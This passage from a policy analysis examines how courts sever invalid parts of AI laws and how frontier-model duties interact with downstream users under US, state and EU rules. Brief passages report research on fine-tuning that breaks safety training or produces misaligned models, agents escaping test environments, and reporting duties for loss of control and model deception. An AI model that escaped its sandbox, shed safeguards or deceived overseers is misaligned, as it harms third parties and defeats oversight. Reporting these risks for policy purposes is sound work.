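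The British rules favor short clauses. Ministers could add AI agents to a cyber security bill at a late stage because a few words were legally enough to create the power. To do the same, an EU legislature would first have had to decide which developers the clause covered and what they had to do.

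## If a court strikes down one part, does the rest survive?

Usually it does, because courts remove only the invalid part. American courts make an exception if the rest can't work alone, or if the legislature plainly wouldn't have passed it alone. This rule saves useful laws, but it can also undo a legislative compromise. If Congress blocks state regulation in exchange for federal audits and a court then voids the audits, the block on the states may remain in force.

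### The federal test

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987). When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it required established carriers to give hiring preference to airline workers who lost their jobs. It also let either chamber cancel any regulation the labor secretary wrote for the program, within 60 legislative days. In 1983 the Court ruled in another case that such one-chamber vetoes are unconstitutional. Fourteen airlines then argued that the hiring requirement had to be struck down along with the veto.

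The justices unanimously disagreed. They held that a court may drop an invalid part "if what is left is fully operative as a law", unless it is evident that Congress would not have enacted the rest without it. If the evidence of what Congress would have done is unclear, a remainder that can operate on its own survives.

The Future Trading Act failed on the first point in 1922 because its valid and invalid parts were so intertwined that the Court would have had to rewrite the act to save it. A legislative veto rarely causes that problem, because the program runs normally whenever Congress doesn't use the veto. In *Alaska Airlines*, the Court therefore concentrated on what the veto had contributed to the "original legislative bargain". Congress might refuse to give an official a broad or controversial power without a strong check on it. But the Court let the hiring duty stand because it was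 so detailed that the secretary had little left to decide, and because members of Congress had focused their debates on protecting workers and hardly mentioned the veto.

*Severability, Checks & Balances, and Executive Power*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, objects to deciding severability one statute at a time. Congress might plausibly have passed any one law without its veto, but it is much harder to believe that it would have handed over all the powers in those laws with none of the checks. The same could happen within one long AI act if courts removed several limits on a regulator in separate cases.

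A challenge to one part of a large statute can put the rest at risk, as the Affordable Care Act shows. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the act's health insurance requirement as a tax, but four dissenting justices would have struck down the whole act, including minor provisions that had little to do with insurance. They compared these provisions to ornaments on a Christmas tree and wrote that "when the tree no longer exists the ornaments are superfluous".

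In 2017 Congress cut the tax for going without insurance to zero. Texas and other states then argued that the insurance requirement was no longer a tax and was therefore unconstitutional, and that the rest of the act had to fall with it. *To Save and Not Destroy* (2019), a brief from the American Constitution Society, a progressive lawyers' group, accused them of trying to "weaponize" severability. The states' argument had an obvious weakness, since Congress itself had disabled the requirement and kept the rest. A federal district judge accepted the argument anyway in 2018. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2021 because the challengers lacked standing, so it never ruled on severability. A lawsuit over the frontier duties in a broad AI act could similarly threaten the act's research grants and school programs.

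### What has changed since 1987

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a 1992 law that stopped most states from legalizing sports betting, ruling that Congress can't order states to keep a ban on their books. The law also barred private people from running betting schemes under state authority and restricted advertising. Congress could probably have passed those rules on their own, but six justices struck them down too because they doubted it would have done so without the ban on state legalization. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that the majority should have removed only the invalid part.

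Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority in *Murphy* but questioned severability doctrine itself. Early American courts, he wrote, declined to enforce an unconstitutional provision in the case before them and went no further. He objected that the modern test makes judges guess what Congress would have done in circumstances it never considered, and leads them to rule on provisions that nobody in the case has standing to challenge.

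In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), unlike in *Murphy*, the Supreme Court kept the rest of the law. Congress had banned most automated calls to cell phones in 1991, then exempted calls collecting government debts in 2015. Political groups that wanted to make automated calls argued that the exemption favored one kind of speech over another. Six justices agreed that this was unconstitutional, but seven voted to remove the exemption and keep the ban, so the groups still couldn't make their calls.

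Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing the lead opinion for three justices on most points, favored a strong presumption that the rest of a law survives. He thought courts should nearly always follow a clause in which Congress says whether it does, and that guessing what Congress would have wanted often fails to produce an answer. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined on this point by Thomas, would instead have barred the government from enforcing the ban against the groups that sued. He argued that removing the exemption did nothing for those groups and harmed debt collectors who weren't part of the case.

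Baude (2023), a law professor's account of severability, explains why many current judges are uneasy with the older test. Judges who stick closely to a statute's text doubt that the question of what Congress would have done has a right answer, and they don't want to appear to be rewriting laws. Baude argues that the Constitution displaces only what conflicts with it, and everything else Congress enacted remains law. On this view, courts would apply a fallback rule written into the statute but disregard Congress's unwritten expectations.

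Kavanaugh's approach and Gorsuch's both endanger a legislative bargain that trades preemption for audits. Under Kavanaugh's, a court that voided the audits would probably leave the preemption clause standing. Under Gorsuch's, the court might not consider the preemption clause, because the developer that sued over audits would have no complaint about preemption. In either case, the safest way to protect the bargain is to write that protection into the statute.

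### Clauses that settle the matter in advance

Under *Alaska Airlines*, a severability clause creates a presumption that the rest of a law survives, and only strong evidence can overcome it. The Supreme Court doesn't treat the lack of a clause as a sign that Congress wanted the whole law to fall. Judges occasionally refuse to apply a clause. In 2016 the Court struck down two Texas abortion restrictions in full, although Texas had written one of the most detailed severability clauses the Court had ever seen.

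A non-severability clause has the opposite effect, making the rest of a law, or a specified part, fall with the invalid provision. Illinois used one in a 2005 act that limited how much juries could award for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases. The same act tightened the state's supervision of malpractice insurers and changed how it disciplined doctors. In *Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital* (2010), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down the limits, and the clause voided the rest of the act, including the insurance and disciplinary changes.

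During the 2001 Senate debate on what became the McCain-Feingold campaign finance law, some senators feared that courts would strike down the limits on political advertising by companies and unions but keep the ban on unlimited donations to parties. They proposed a clause under which, if courts struck down one of the law's main parts, the others would fall too. The Senate voted it down. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the limits on spending by companies and unions, while the ban on unlimited donations to national parties stayed in force.

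The state frontier laws all have ordinary severability clauses, though New York's is hard to find. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1425* (2025) shows that the original RAISE Act had one among its permanent sections. An amending act signed on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026) replaced all of those sections. Section 1425 now covers something else, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) no longer lists a severability section. The clause is now in section 4 of the amending act (New York State Senate, *S.8828*, 2026), and a section can be binding law without appearing in the published code.

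Illinois's act also contains severability provisions, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Illinois drafters usually refer to a general state statute that makes every act severable unless the act provides otherwise, so the law would probably be severable even without its own clause. New York has a more emphatic clause in its law on AI companions, chatbots designed to simulate a relationship. The New York State Senate's *Severability* (2025) gives the text, which includes what the legislature would have done if part of the law were invalid.

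| Law | Severability language |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A ruling against one part "shall not affect other provisions or applications" that can work without it |
| New York's RAISE Act | A judgment against one part "shall not affect, impair, or invalidate the remainder thereof" |
| New York's AI companion law | The same, and the act "would have been enacted even if such invalid provisions had not been included" |
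| Illinois's SB 315 | Severability provisions, according to LegiScan |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | None |

Only the California clause mentions "applications". It would let a court excuse one kind of developer, such as a nonprofit that gives its models away, from a duty and keep the duty for everyone else. A New York court could reach the same result, but New York's clause lists only pieces of text, from a clause up to a section or part.

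The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives contains no severability clause, and the contents list of the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), doesn't include one either. The omission is probably deliberate. The drafting manual that House lawyers use advises that such a clause is unnecessary because courts already presume severability, unless the clause specifies which provisions should fall together. A legislative bargain needs that kind of clause, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't have one.

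A new law that amends an older one can sometimes rely on the older law's severability clause. In *Barr*, the justices applied the clause in the Communications Act of 1934 because Congress had placed the 1991 ban on automated calls in that act. In *Alaska Airlines*, the Court doubted that the hiring program could use the clause in a 1958 aviation law, because the program was new and didn't amend that law. The frontier duties in the FRONTIER Act also don't amend an older law, so they have no obvious clause to rely on.

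### A worked example: the court voids the audits

Suppose a federal statute has three parts. Licensed private verifiers must audit developers, developers must report safety incidents to the government, and states may not impose audit or reporting rules of their own. A court strikes down the audit requirement because the statute let private firms give developers binding orders without government review.

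We can see who loses by assigning each part a value for each of the two groups that passed the statute, as in the earlier vote-trading example. Zero means no federal law, with the states free to regulate.

| Part | Safety bloc | Industry bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | +3 | −2 |
| Incident reports | +1 | −1 |
| Ban on state rules | −2 | +4 |
| Whole statute | +2 | +1 |

**With no severability clause**, the court first asks whether the rest of the statute can operate without the audits. It can, since a government office can receive incident reports without auditors, and the ban on state rules only needs courts to apply it. The court then asks whether Congress would have passed the rest without the audits. Opponents of the ban could point to speeches and committee reports that describe it as a concession made in exchange for the audits. Its defenders would answer that the statute still contains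 a federal safety duty, and that legislators' speeches aren't law. The defenders would probably win, leaving the safety bloc with 1 − 2 = −1 and the industry bloc with −1 + 4 = +3.

A court could also strike down only some of the limits on the states. The FRONTIER Act closes transparency, audits and incident reporting to the states, each in a separate paragraph. A judge could conclude that Congress would not have stopped states from requiring audits if no federal verifier could replace them, but would still have wanted one national system of incident reports. Only the paragraph on audits would then fall.

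**With a severability clause**, that compromise becomes much less likely. The challengers would need strong evidence that Congress wanted the ban to depend on the audits, even though it voted for text that implies the opposite. The safety bloc would again end up with −1 and the industry bloc with +3, so a clause that lawyers regard as routine would have favored the industry bloc.

**If a clause ties preemption to the audits**, the ban on state rules ends when a court strikes down the audits. The incident-reporting requirement survives, so the safety bloc scores +1 and the industry bloc −1. Developers must report incidents to the federal government and also comply with any state rules. State laws the ban displaced would normally apply again without a new vote, because preemption suspends a state law but doesn't repeal it.

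**If the whole statute is non-severable**, both groups return to zero.

| Clause | What survives | Safety bloc | Industry bloc | Who loses the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probably reports and the ban | −1 | +3 | Safety bloc |
| Severability | Almost certainly reports and the ban | −1 | +3 | Safety bloc |
| Ban tied to audits | Reports | +1 | −1 | Industry bloc |
| Whole statute non-severable | Nothing | 0 | 0 | Both lose what they gained |

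The choice of clause also affects who will sue. With a severability clause, the industry bloc gains 2 points if a court strikes down the audits, so a developer has good reason to challenge them. With the tying clause, the bloc loses 2 points, so a developer that values preemption would rather keep the audits.

The clause can decide whether the statute passes. If *p* is the chance that a court voids the audits, the safety bloc's expected payoff from a statute with a severability clause is 2(1 − *p*) − *p*, which is positive only if *p* is below two-thirds. With the tying clause, the industry bloc's expected payoff is (1 − *p*) − *p*, which is positive only if *p* is below one-half. Both blocs would accept either clause if they thought the audits were likely to survive. Each side should care more about the wording as the audits become more doubtful.

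A tying clause needs careful drafting because courts can block a provision without voiding it. A judge might stop the government from enforcing the audit requirement against one company, or suspend the requirement for a year during an appeal. The clause should specify which of these events lifts the ban on state rules, and for which developers.

The real FRONTIER Act has more than three parts, and a ruling that struck down its licensed-verifier provisions would leave an odd mix of provisions in force. Large developers would still have to hire an outside firm every year to check that they followed their own frameworks, because a separate section requires this and the firm needs no license. The Government Accountability Office would still have to report annually on the market for licensed verifiers, although there would be no such market. States still could not impose new audit duties.

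The emergency powers carry a greater risk, because the commerce secretary's orders would be the only federal means of stopping a model that threatens an imminent catastrophe. The bill's drafters expected a constitutional challenge to these powers, since they preserved the right to bring one, but they didn't specify what would happen if it succeeded. If a court struck down the power to issue orders but kept the rule against using any other power, the federal government could not stop a model on the ground that it threatens an imminent catastrophe. A court would probably strike down that rule too, because Congress evidently meant to control how the government stops such models, and few members would have voted to abolish its power to do so. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

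### California's three questions

When a court finds part of a state law invalid, the state's own severability rules determine what happens to the rest. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Leavitt v. Jane L.* (1996) that this applies in federal court too. New York's courts ask whether the legislature would have wanted the law enforced without the invalid part or rejected altogether. California's courts use a three-part test.

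- The invalid part is **grammatically** separable if judges can delete it and leave a coherent text.
- It is **functionally** separable if what remains is complete and can operate alone.
- It is **volitionally** separable if the legislature would have adopted the remainder had it foreseen the ruling.

A California case from 2011 shows how a court can undo a legislative bargain when the answer to all three questions is yes. To help close a budget gap, the legislature passed two bills on the local agencies that redeveloped run-down areas. One abolished the agencies, and the other let them continue if their cities made large payments to benefit schools and other local services. In *California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos*, the state Supreme Court struck down the payment bill but upheld the abolition, finding that the legislature would have passed the abolition by itself. About 400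 agencies closed, although most could have survived under the legislature's original terms.

The closest precedent for AI transparency rules is *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A 2022 California law, AB 587, required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to publish their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. The reports had to state whether and how a company defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and detail how it moderated such posts. X, formerly Twitter, argued that this forced it to speak on contested political subjects.

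In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the parts on these categories probably violated the First Amendment. It didn't strike down the rest, but told the trial judge to decide whether the category rules were severable and, if so, whether any other challenged provision should also be blocked. The judge never had to decide, because California settled in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce the category rules and to pay about $346,000 of X's legal fees. The duty to publish terms of service remains, but only because the parties accepted that outcome.

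The same appeals court gave a clearer example of grammatical separability a month before *X Corp.*, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. It blocked the part of a children's online safety law that required companies to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. Another provision gave companies 90 days to correct violations, but only if they had substantially complied with the assessment duty. The court also blocked that provision because its wording depended on the assessments. It sent most of the law back to the trial judge.

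SB 53 could face an argument like X's, since it makes developers publish their views on catastrophic risk. The comparison is imperfect because a frontier framework describes a company's own safety procedures, while AB 587 required companies to state their positions on some of the most disputed subjects in politics. If a court found part of SB 53 invalid, the statute's text indicates what would follow.

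SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A court could strike down the summary requirement and keep the rest, because the duty to publish the basic facts doesn't refer to the summaries. It couldn't easily strike down the basic facts and keep the summaries, because the summaries have to go into "the transparency report required by paragraph (1)".

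Losing the duty to have a framework would do more damage. Large developers carry out their risk assessments under the framework, so the summaries would have little to report. The ban on false statements about following the framework, and the penalty for not following it, would have nothing to apply to. Incident reporting doesn't depend on the framework and would survive, as would the plan for a public computing cluster. Most of the whistleblower protection would also survive, because it covers warnings about catastrophic danger as well as reports of violations.

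The severability clause would also save a less popular provision. SB 53 blocks city and county rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If a court voided the framework duty, San Francisco still couldn't replace it with its own. The Illinois act that requires outside audits similarly reserves AI regulation to the state, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states therefore limit their cities' power to regulate AI, as their own governments fear Congress will limit theirs.

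SB 53 treats federal preemption in the same piecemeal way. It doesn't apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", so if Congress barred states from requiring incident reports, the act's reporting duty would stop and the rest of the act would continue to apply. If the ban later expired or a court struck it down, the reporting duty would apply again.

### Lawsuits over state AI laws

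Courts have so far considered narrower AI laws than the frontier acts, and severability has only occasionally mattered. The best example is *Kohls v. Bonta*, a challenge to a 2024 California law on deceptive AI content about elections. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, sued after Governor Newsom criticized one of his parodies of Kamala Harris. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked almost the whole law but left in force a requirement that audio-only content include a spoken disclosure, because he thought the burden was reasonable. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment.

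The case closest to frontier transparency concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and compelled it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. Courts consider severability only if a challenger shows that some provision is invalid, so the judge didn't need to consider it.

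In April 2026 xAI also sued over Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado's legislature replaced the law the following month, before any court had decided whether part of it could survive. Settlements and amendments like these explain why there are so few rulings. A state that expects to lose one provision can often negotiate or rewrite the law, which lets it choose what to keep.

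No court is known to have ruled on whether a frontier-model law is valid. The New York and Illinois acts do not take effect until 1 January 2027, and SB 53 gives developers less to object to than broader laws do. A suit against Illinois would be the most revealing, because its act combines mandatory audits with a limit on local regulation.

### The European Union, Canada and South Korea

EU judges use an objective test. The Court of Justice can annul part of a law only if removing that part would not alter the substance of the rest. It doesn't ask what Parliament and the Council would have agreed to if they had known that part would be annulled, so evidence of a political bargain has no direct weight.

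Poland met this limit when it challenged the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 17 makes large platforms liable for users' uploads unless they take certain steps, some of which lead them to filter content. Poland asked the Court to remove only the steps that lead to filtering. In 2022 the Court refused to consider this request because the rest of the article would have been a different and much more lenient set of rules. It then considered Poland's alternative request, to annul the whole article, and rejected it.

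Under the test, the Court will not split a bargain whose two halves are closely connected in the text. Suppose a rival company asked the Court to remove the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models but keep the duties. That would impose the duties on developers whom the legislature had deliberately exempted, so the Court would probably refuse to remove the exemptions alone. The rules on police use of facial recognition were part of the same political deal as the model rules, but they work independently, so the Court could annul either set and leave the other.

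The EU treaties also let judges soften the effect of a ruling by keeping an annulled measure in force until lawmakers replace it, as they did in 2012 with the rules on patrols at sea. American courts have no such general power, but they sometimes delay their judgments for a similar reason.

Canadian courts ask whether the remainder is so bound up with the invalid part that it can't survive on its own, or whether the legislature would have enacted it alone. Bill C-27 would have made this question easy to answer because it contained three separate acts. A ruling against the AI act would have had little effect on the privacy law, even though Parliament had to pass the two together. In South Korea, the Constitutional Court normally rules only on the provision before it, but it can void a whole statute if the rest can't be enforced without that provision.

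### Severing British regulations

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so they sever only delegated legislation. The leading case, *DPP v Hutchinson* (1990), came from the protests at Greenham Common, an English air base where the United States kept nuclear missiles. The defence secretary had made byelaws banning everyone from the base without permission. The Act that gave him this power didn't let him interfere with rights of common, such as the grazing rights some local people had there. Two protesters convicted of entering the base argued that the byelaws were invalid, though neither had grazing rights.

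The House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed the convictions. Lord Bridge distinguished two kinds of severability. Regulations are textually severable if judges can cut out words and leave a coherent text. They are substantially severable if what remains is "essentially unchanged in its legislative purpose, operation and effect". A court normally requires both. If there are no words to cut, it can still enforce the valid part, but only if this does not change the regulation's substantial purpose and effect. The Greenham byelaws failed because they were meant to keep the base secure, and they could not do that if it had to admit people with grazing rights.

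The same test would apply to regulations that ministers made under the clause on AI agents in the cyber security bill. Suppose one regulation required developers to hand over records after an agent disrupted a hospital, and another required them to test all models for help with biological weapons. A court could quash the testing rule and keep the rule on records. But if ministers wrote a single rule that developers must "test models for dangerous capabilities", the court could not fix it by deleting words. Limiting the rule to failures of human control over agents would make it a much narrower duty, so the court would probably quash all of it. Ministers who want part of their rules to survive a challenge should therefore write each duty separately.

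## Can frontier-model duties work without the rest of an AI law?

Most frontier-model duties can work alone. A developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities, guard its weights and report a loss of control whether or not the same law regulates hiring software or chatbots. The rest of the law depends more on the frontier duties, because companies that build products on a model need information that only its developer has. Frontier duties work least well alone when they concern events after release, such as warning customers about a model's limits or stopping a model that thousands of firms have already copied.

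### Four organizations and one mistake

Suppose company A trains a frontier model. Company B fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller, specialized dataset) with transcripts of emergency medical calls. Company C builds B's version into an agent that ranks calls by urgency and dispatches ambulances. An ambulance service uses the agent.

| Stage | Risks that become visible | Who holds the evidence |
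|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, theft of the weights, an agent breaking out of a test | A, in its training data, test results and server logs |
| Fine-tuning | Weakened safeguards, errors learned from the new data | B, in the transcripts and its own tests |
| Building the product | An agent with too much power, such as dispatching without approval | C, in its code, settings and logs |
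| Use | Wrong rankings, harm to patients, staff who stop checking | The ambulance service, in its call and patient records |

Suppose the agent ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint. A's model may handle a regional dialect badly, B may have trained on wrongly labeled transcripts, C's software may cut off long calls, or the dispatchers may have stopped checking the rankings. The ambulance service discovers the mistake, but it can confirm only the last explanation from its own records.

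A service built on a frontier model may not notice a pattern in the model's mistakes. If the model makes a particular mistake once in 100,000 calls, a service that makes 1,000 calls a month will see it about once in eight years. Five hundred such services would together see it about five times a month, but nobody will know this unless someone collects their reports.

Risks also change along the chain. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The new version then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. Even if company A tested its model thoroughly, the results might not apply to the version company B sells.

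But some protections are available only to A. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the data they used to train language models from scratch. The models then resisted long attempts to teach them that material by fine-tuning. Neither B nor C could have done this, because neither chose the original data. However, the models could still use dangerous information that somebody put in their prompts, so a product that searches the web for its users could undo part of the protection. The models were also much smaller than frontier models.

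### How the EU divides models from systems

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds what people need to use it, such as an interface.

Company A's duties come from the model rules and don't depend on what customers do with the model. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with systemic risk also have the extra safety and security duties.

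Company C's duties come from the system rules, which depend on intended use. The act lists ranking emergency calls as a high-risk use, so C would have to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that the agent is accurate enough. C would also have to show that the training data was suitable, although A selected most of it. The ambulance service, as the "deployer", has lighter duties, including following the instructions and assigning competent staff to oversee the agent.

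Three provisions join the two sets of rules.

Article 53 requires A to give documentation to companies that want to build its model into their systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough for those companies to meet their own duties. It must also describe the tasks the model suits, its input and output formats, and its training data. Developers that sign the code of practice also agree to answer further questions from these companies, normally within 14 days. Open-source developers are exempt unless their models have systemic risk. C can complain to the AI Office if the documentation is inadequate.

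Article 25 sets out who is responsible when a system changes hands. Suppose the ambulance service had bought a general office assistant and started using it to rank calls. By giving the product a high-risk purpose, the service would become its provider and take on C's duties. The original supplier would have to hand over information and give reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A supplier can easily use this exception by adding one sentence to its terms. The article also requires C to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and help C needs.

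Normally the AI Office supervises A's model and a national authority supervises C's agent. Under Article 75, if A builds the agent itself, the AI Office can supervise both, so one body sees the whole chain. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 strengthened the Commission's role in supervision but left some fields, such as policing, to national authorities. When different companies make the model and the system, Article 75 lets a national authority ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model that the authority needs but can't get itself.

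The EU has applied its model rules almost on their own since August 2025, because most of the high-risk rules are not yet in force. Lawmakers have since postponed those rules to December 2027 or later. A must evaluate and secure its model just as it would if the high-risk rules applied. It must also write documentation to help C meet duties that C doesn't yet have. C can still use that documentation to build a better agent, but a national authority has less reason to check whether C does.

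### When a fine-tuner becomes a developer

Company B fits neither set of rules neatly because it changed a model but didn't build a product. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much the original took, it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

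If A trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations, B would need more than 10^25 to qualify. Fine-tuning on a set of transcripts might take 10^21, one ten-thousandth of that amount. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at the time. A modifier that does reach it generally has to document only its own changes.

A threshold this high spares thousands of small firms from duties meant for large developers, but removing a model's safeguards can take very little computing. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. In the EU, C would have to catch such a change in B's model because ranking emergency calls is a high-risk use. If C were selling a chatbot for amateur chemists instead, nobody would have a clear duty to test B's version for dangerous knowledge. Rules about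 systems fill some of the gaps that a computing threshold leaves, but only for the uses that legislators have listed.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act went to the opposite extreme. Its preemption section, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, treated anyone who fine-tuned a model as the developer of the result, however little computing the fine-tuning took. A European firm takes on duties when it counts as a model provider, whereas an American firm that counted as a developer would have gained protection from state laws about developing AI. Unless its model was a frontier model, the American firm would have had no federal duties under the draft to replace the state ones.

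### Which duties could stand in a bill of their own

The table lists what each duty needs from outside itself. "Another party's data" means information that the frontier developer doesn't have.

| Duty | Shared definition | Institution | Delegated rule | Another party's data | Could it stand in a standalone bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Frontier model, catastrophic risk | Someone to enforce it | Helpful, not essential | Little before release, some afterwards | Yes |
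| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident | An office to receive reports | Form and secure channel | None for internal incidents, customers' records for others | Yes for internal incidents, partly for others |
| Audits | The framework or standard to check against | A licensing body, if auditors need licenses | Needed for licenses | Little | Yes, if the bill also requires a framework |
| Downstream documentation | Who counts as a customer building on the model | Someone to hear complaints | Helpful, because contents change | What customers intend to build | Yes, but much less useful |
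| Corrective orders | Imminent risk, and which altered models count | An official with technical staff | Published test methods help | Who uses the model and for what | Yes against the developer, not against every copy |

California's SB 53, an example of the top row, has applied since January 2026 without a comprehensive state AI act. Developers can meet its framework duty without anything from the ambulance service in the example, and the act contains all the definitions that duty relies on. Illinois's frontier act requires audits and also has no rules for the use of AI.

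Incident reporting is harder to separate. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model, all of which a developer can find in its own systems. They would also have to report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which a customer may see first. The bill excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". An official would need C's records as well as A's to decide whether that exclusion applied to a failed dispatch system, but the reporting duty falls on A.

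The June draft would have partly solved this by letting any member of the public send the government a confidential report about a critical safety incident. An ambulance service could then have reported one without waiting for A, but it wouldn't have had to, and an operator afraid of lawsuits might not. The British clause on AI agents instead works through the operators of essential services and their suppliers. A legislature that wanted a full record of incidents would need to put a reporting duty on both developers and operators.

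Downstream documentation loses the most when frontier-model duties are separated from the rest of an AI law. In the EU, it is mainly meant to help product makers comply with their own rules, and the FRONTIER Act sets no such rules for them. The bill does require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, which would give C some information. The nearest American equivalent to Article 53 was in another part of the June draft, which directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to run a pilot program on templates for documenting models. Developers could have ignored the templates, and after the sponsors split the package, the templates were no longer in the same bill as the binding duties.

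An emergency order would need the cooperation of companies that the bill's main duties don't cover. Under the U.S. House text, an order covers any fine-tuned, compressed or merged version of the named model, as well as later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act in concert with them. If another company runs its version on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off. If the developer published the weights and the other company downloaded them a year ago, the order covers that company's version but may not bind the company itself.

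Switching off a model can also cause harm. The Secretary of Commerce could limit an order to particular users or purposes, which might let the ambulance service keep its agent while others lost access. To do that safely, the Secretary would need to know that the service existed and had no backup. The bill requires developers to register, but not the companies that build on their models.

### Developing AI and using it

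Sponsors of federal preemption have tried to solve the problem of overlapping laws with a simple division of authority. Under the June draft, Congress would have regulated how companies develop models, and states would have regulated how people use them. The draft defined development as what a developer does before deploying the model, including setting training goals and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. State laws on activities at or after deployment would have survived, along with general laws and ordinary lawsuits.

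Three cases show how the line works.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the draft would have preempted AB 2013, the California law on training-data summaries that xAI challenged. It objects that AB 2013 covers start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. That is a reason to dislike the law, but it doesn't establish that the law regulates development. The duty applies when a developer makes a system available to Californians, and the draft preserved state laws on the "offering" of AI products. California could argue that it regulates what a seller must disclose, and a developer could answer that the disclosure is about training. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court would have had to choose between them.

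Trahan's office had called the state frontier laws "federalized" rather than preempted, but Roll Call pointed out that the bill made no such distinction. One clause would have displaced AB 2013 along with them, but the draft's federal duties would have replaced only the frontier laws. Company C would have lost a public source of information about whether A's model was trained on much medical language.

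**Watermarks.** California's SB 942 requires providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio those systems generate. Providers must also require licensees to keep this function, and must end the license if they learn that a licensee has removed it. Trahan's office said that the draft would preempt part of the law.

A company can add a watermark by attaching information to a finished image, which makes the requirement look like a rule about use, or by fine-tuning the model so that every image carries the mark, which makes it look like a rule about development. Researchers at Meta and their colleagues took the second approach in 2023 with a method called Stable Signature. The law leaves the choice of method open, so a company that chose to comply during training could argue that the law regulates development. The licensing rule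 would probably survive, because it governs a contract made after the system exists, but it would have little purpose if the state could not require the mark.

**An agent that does harm in a test.** Suppose A is testing an unreleased agent's hacking skills. The agent breaks out of the test environment and damages a shipping company's records, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. B, C and the ambulance service have no part in this because A hasn't released anything, and the shipping company never agreed to use the model. A law about use would have nobody to regulate except A.

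A state that required developers to isolate agents during tests would be regulating development in the ordinary sense. But the June draft defined "deploy" in two ways. For its federal safety duties, a developer deployed a model by making it available to a third party, and sharing it for assessment didn't count. For preemption, the definition was making it "available for use", with no mention of a third party. If A's own engineers had been using the agent for weeks, California could have argued that A had already deployed it and that the state's rule therefore survived. If the agent had never left the test team, the rule would probably have been preempted. In either case, the shipping company could have sued A after the damage occurred, because the draft preserved common-law remedies.

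The FRONTIER Act instead limits state authority by type of duty, barring state rules only on transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the preemption clause preserves general laws, protections for minors, and state rules on deployers and users. The answers for the July bill in this table are estimates based on that description.

| State measure | June draft: no state laws on development | FRONTIER Act: no new state duties in three areas |
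|---|---|---|
| Summaries of training data (AB 2013) | Preempted, according to its sponsors | Probably survives, since it doesn't concern catastrophic risk |
| Watermarks (SB 942) | Partly preempted, according to its sponsors | Probably survives |
| Developers must isolate agents during tests | Probably preempted, unless internal use counts as deployment | Probably survives, since it isn't about transparency, audits or reports |
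| Developers must report an agent's escape to the state | Preempted before deployment | Probably preempted |
| Ambulance services must have a person approve each ranking | Survives | Survives |
| Negligence lawsuit by the shipping company | Survives | Survives |

Dividing authority by duty gives clearer answers because a court doesn't have to decide when a model's development ended. Some cases are still hard. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own use is both a developer and a deployer, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether the protections for other state laws would hold if courts read "developer" broadly. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group, raised a related problem at the December panel that Keith reported on. If states define AI products differently, a company may not know which rules cover it, even if federal law defines "frontier model".

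### Should models have a law of their own?

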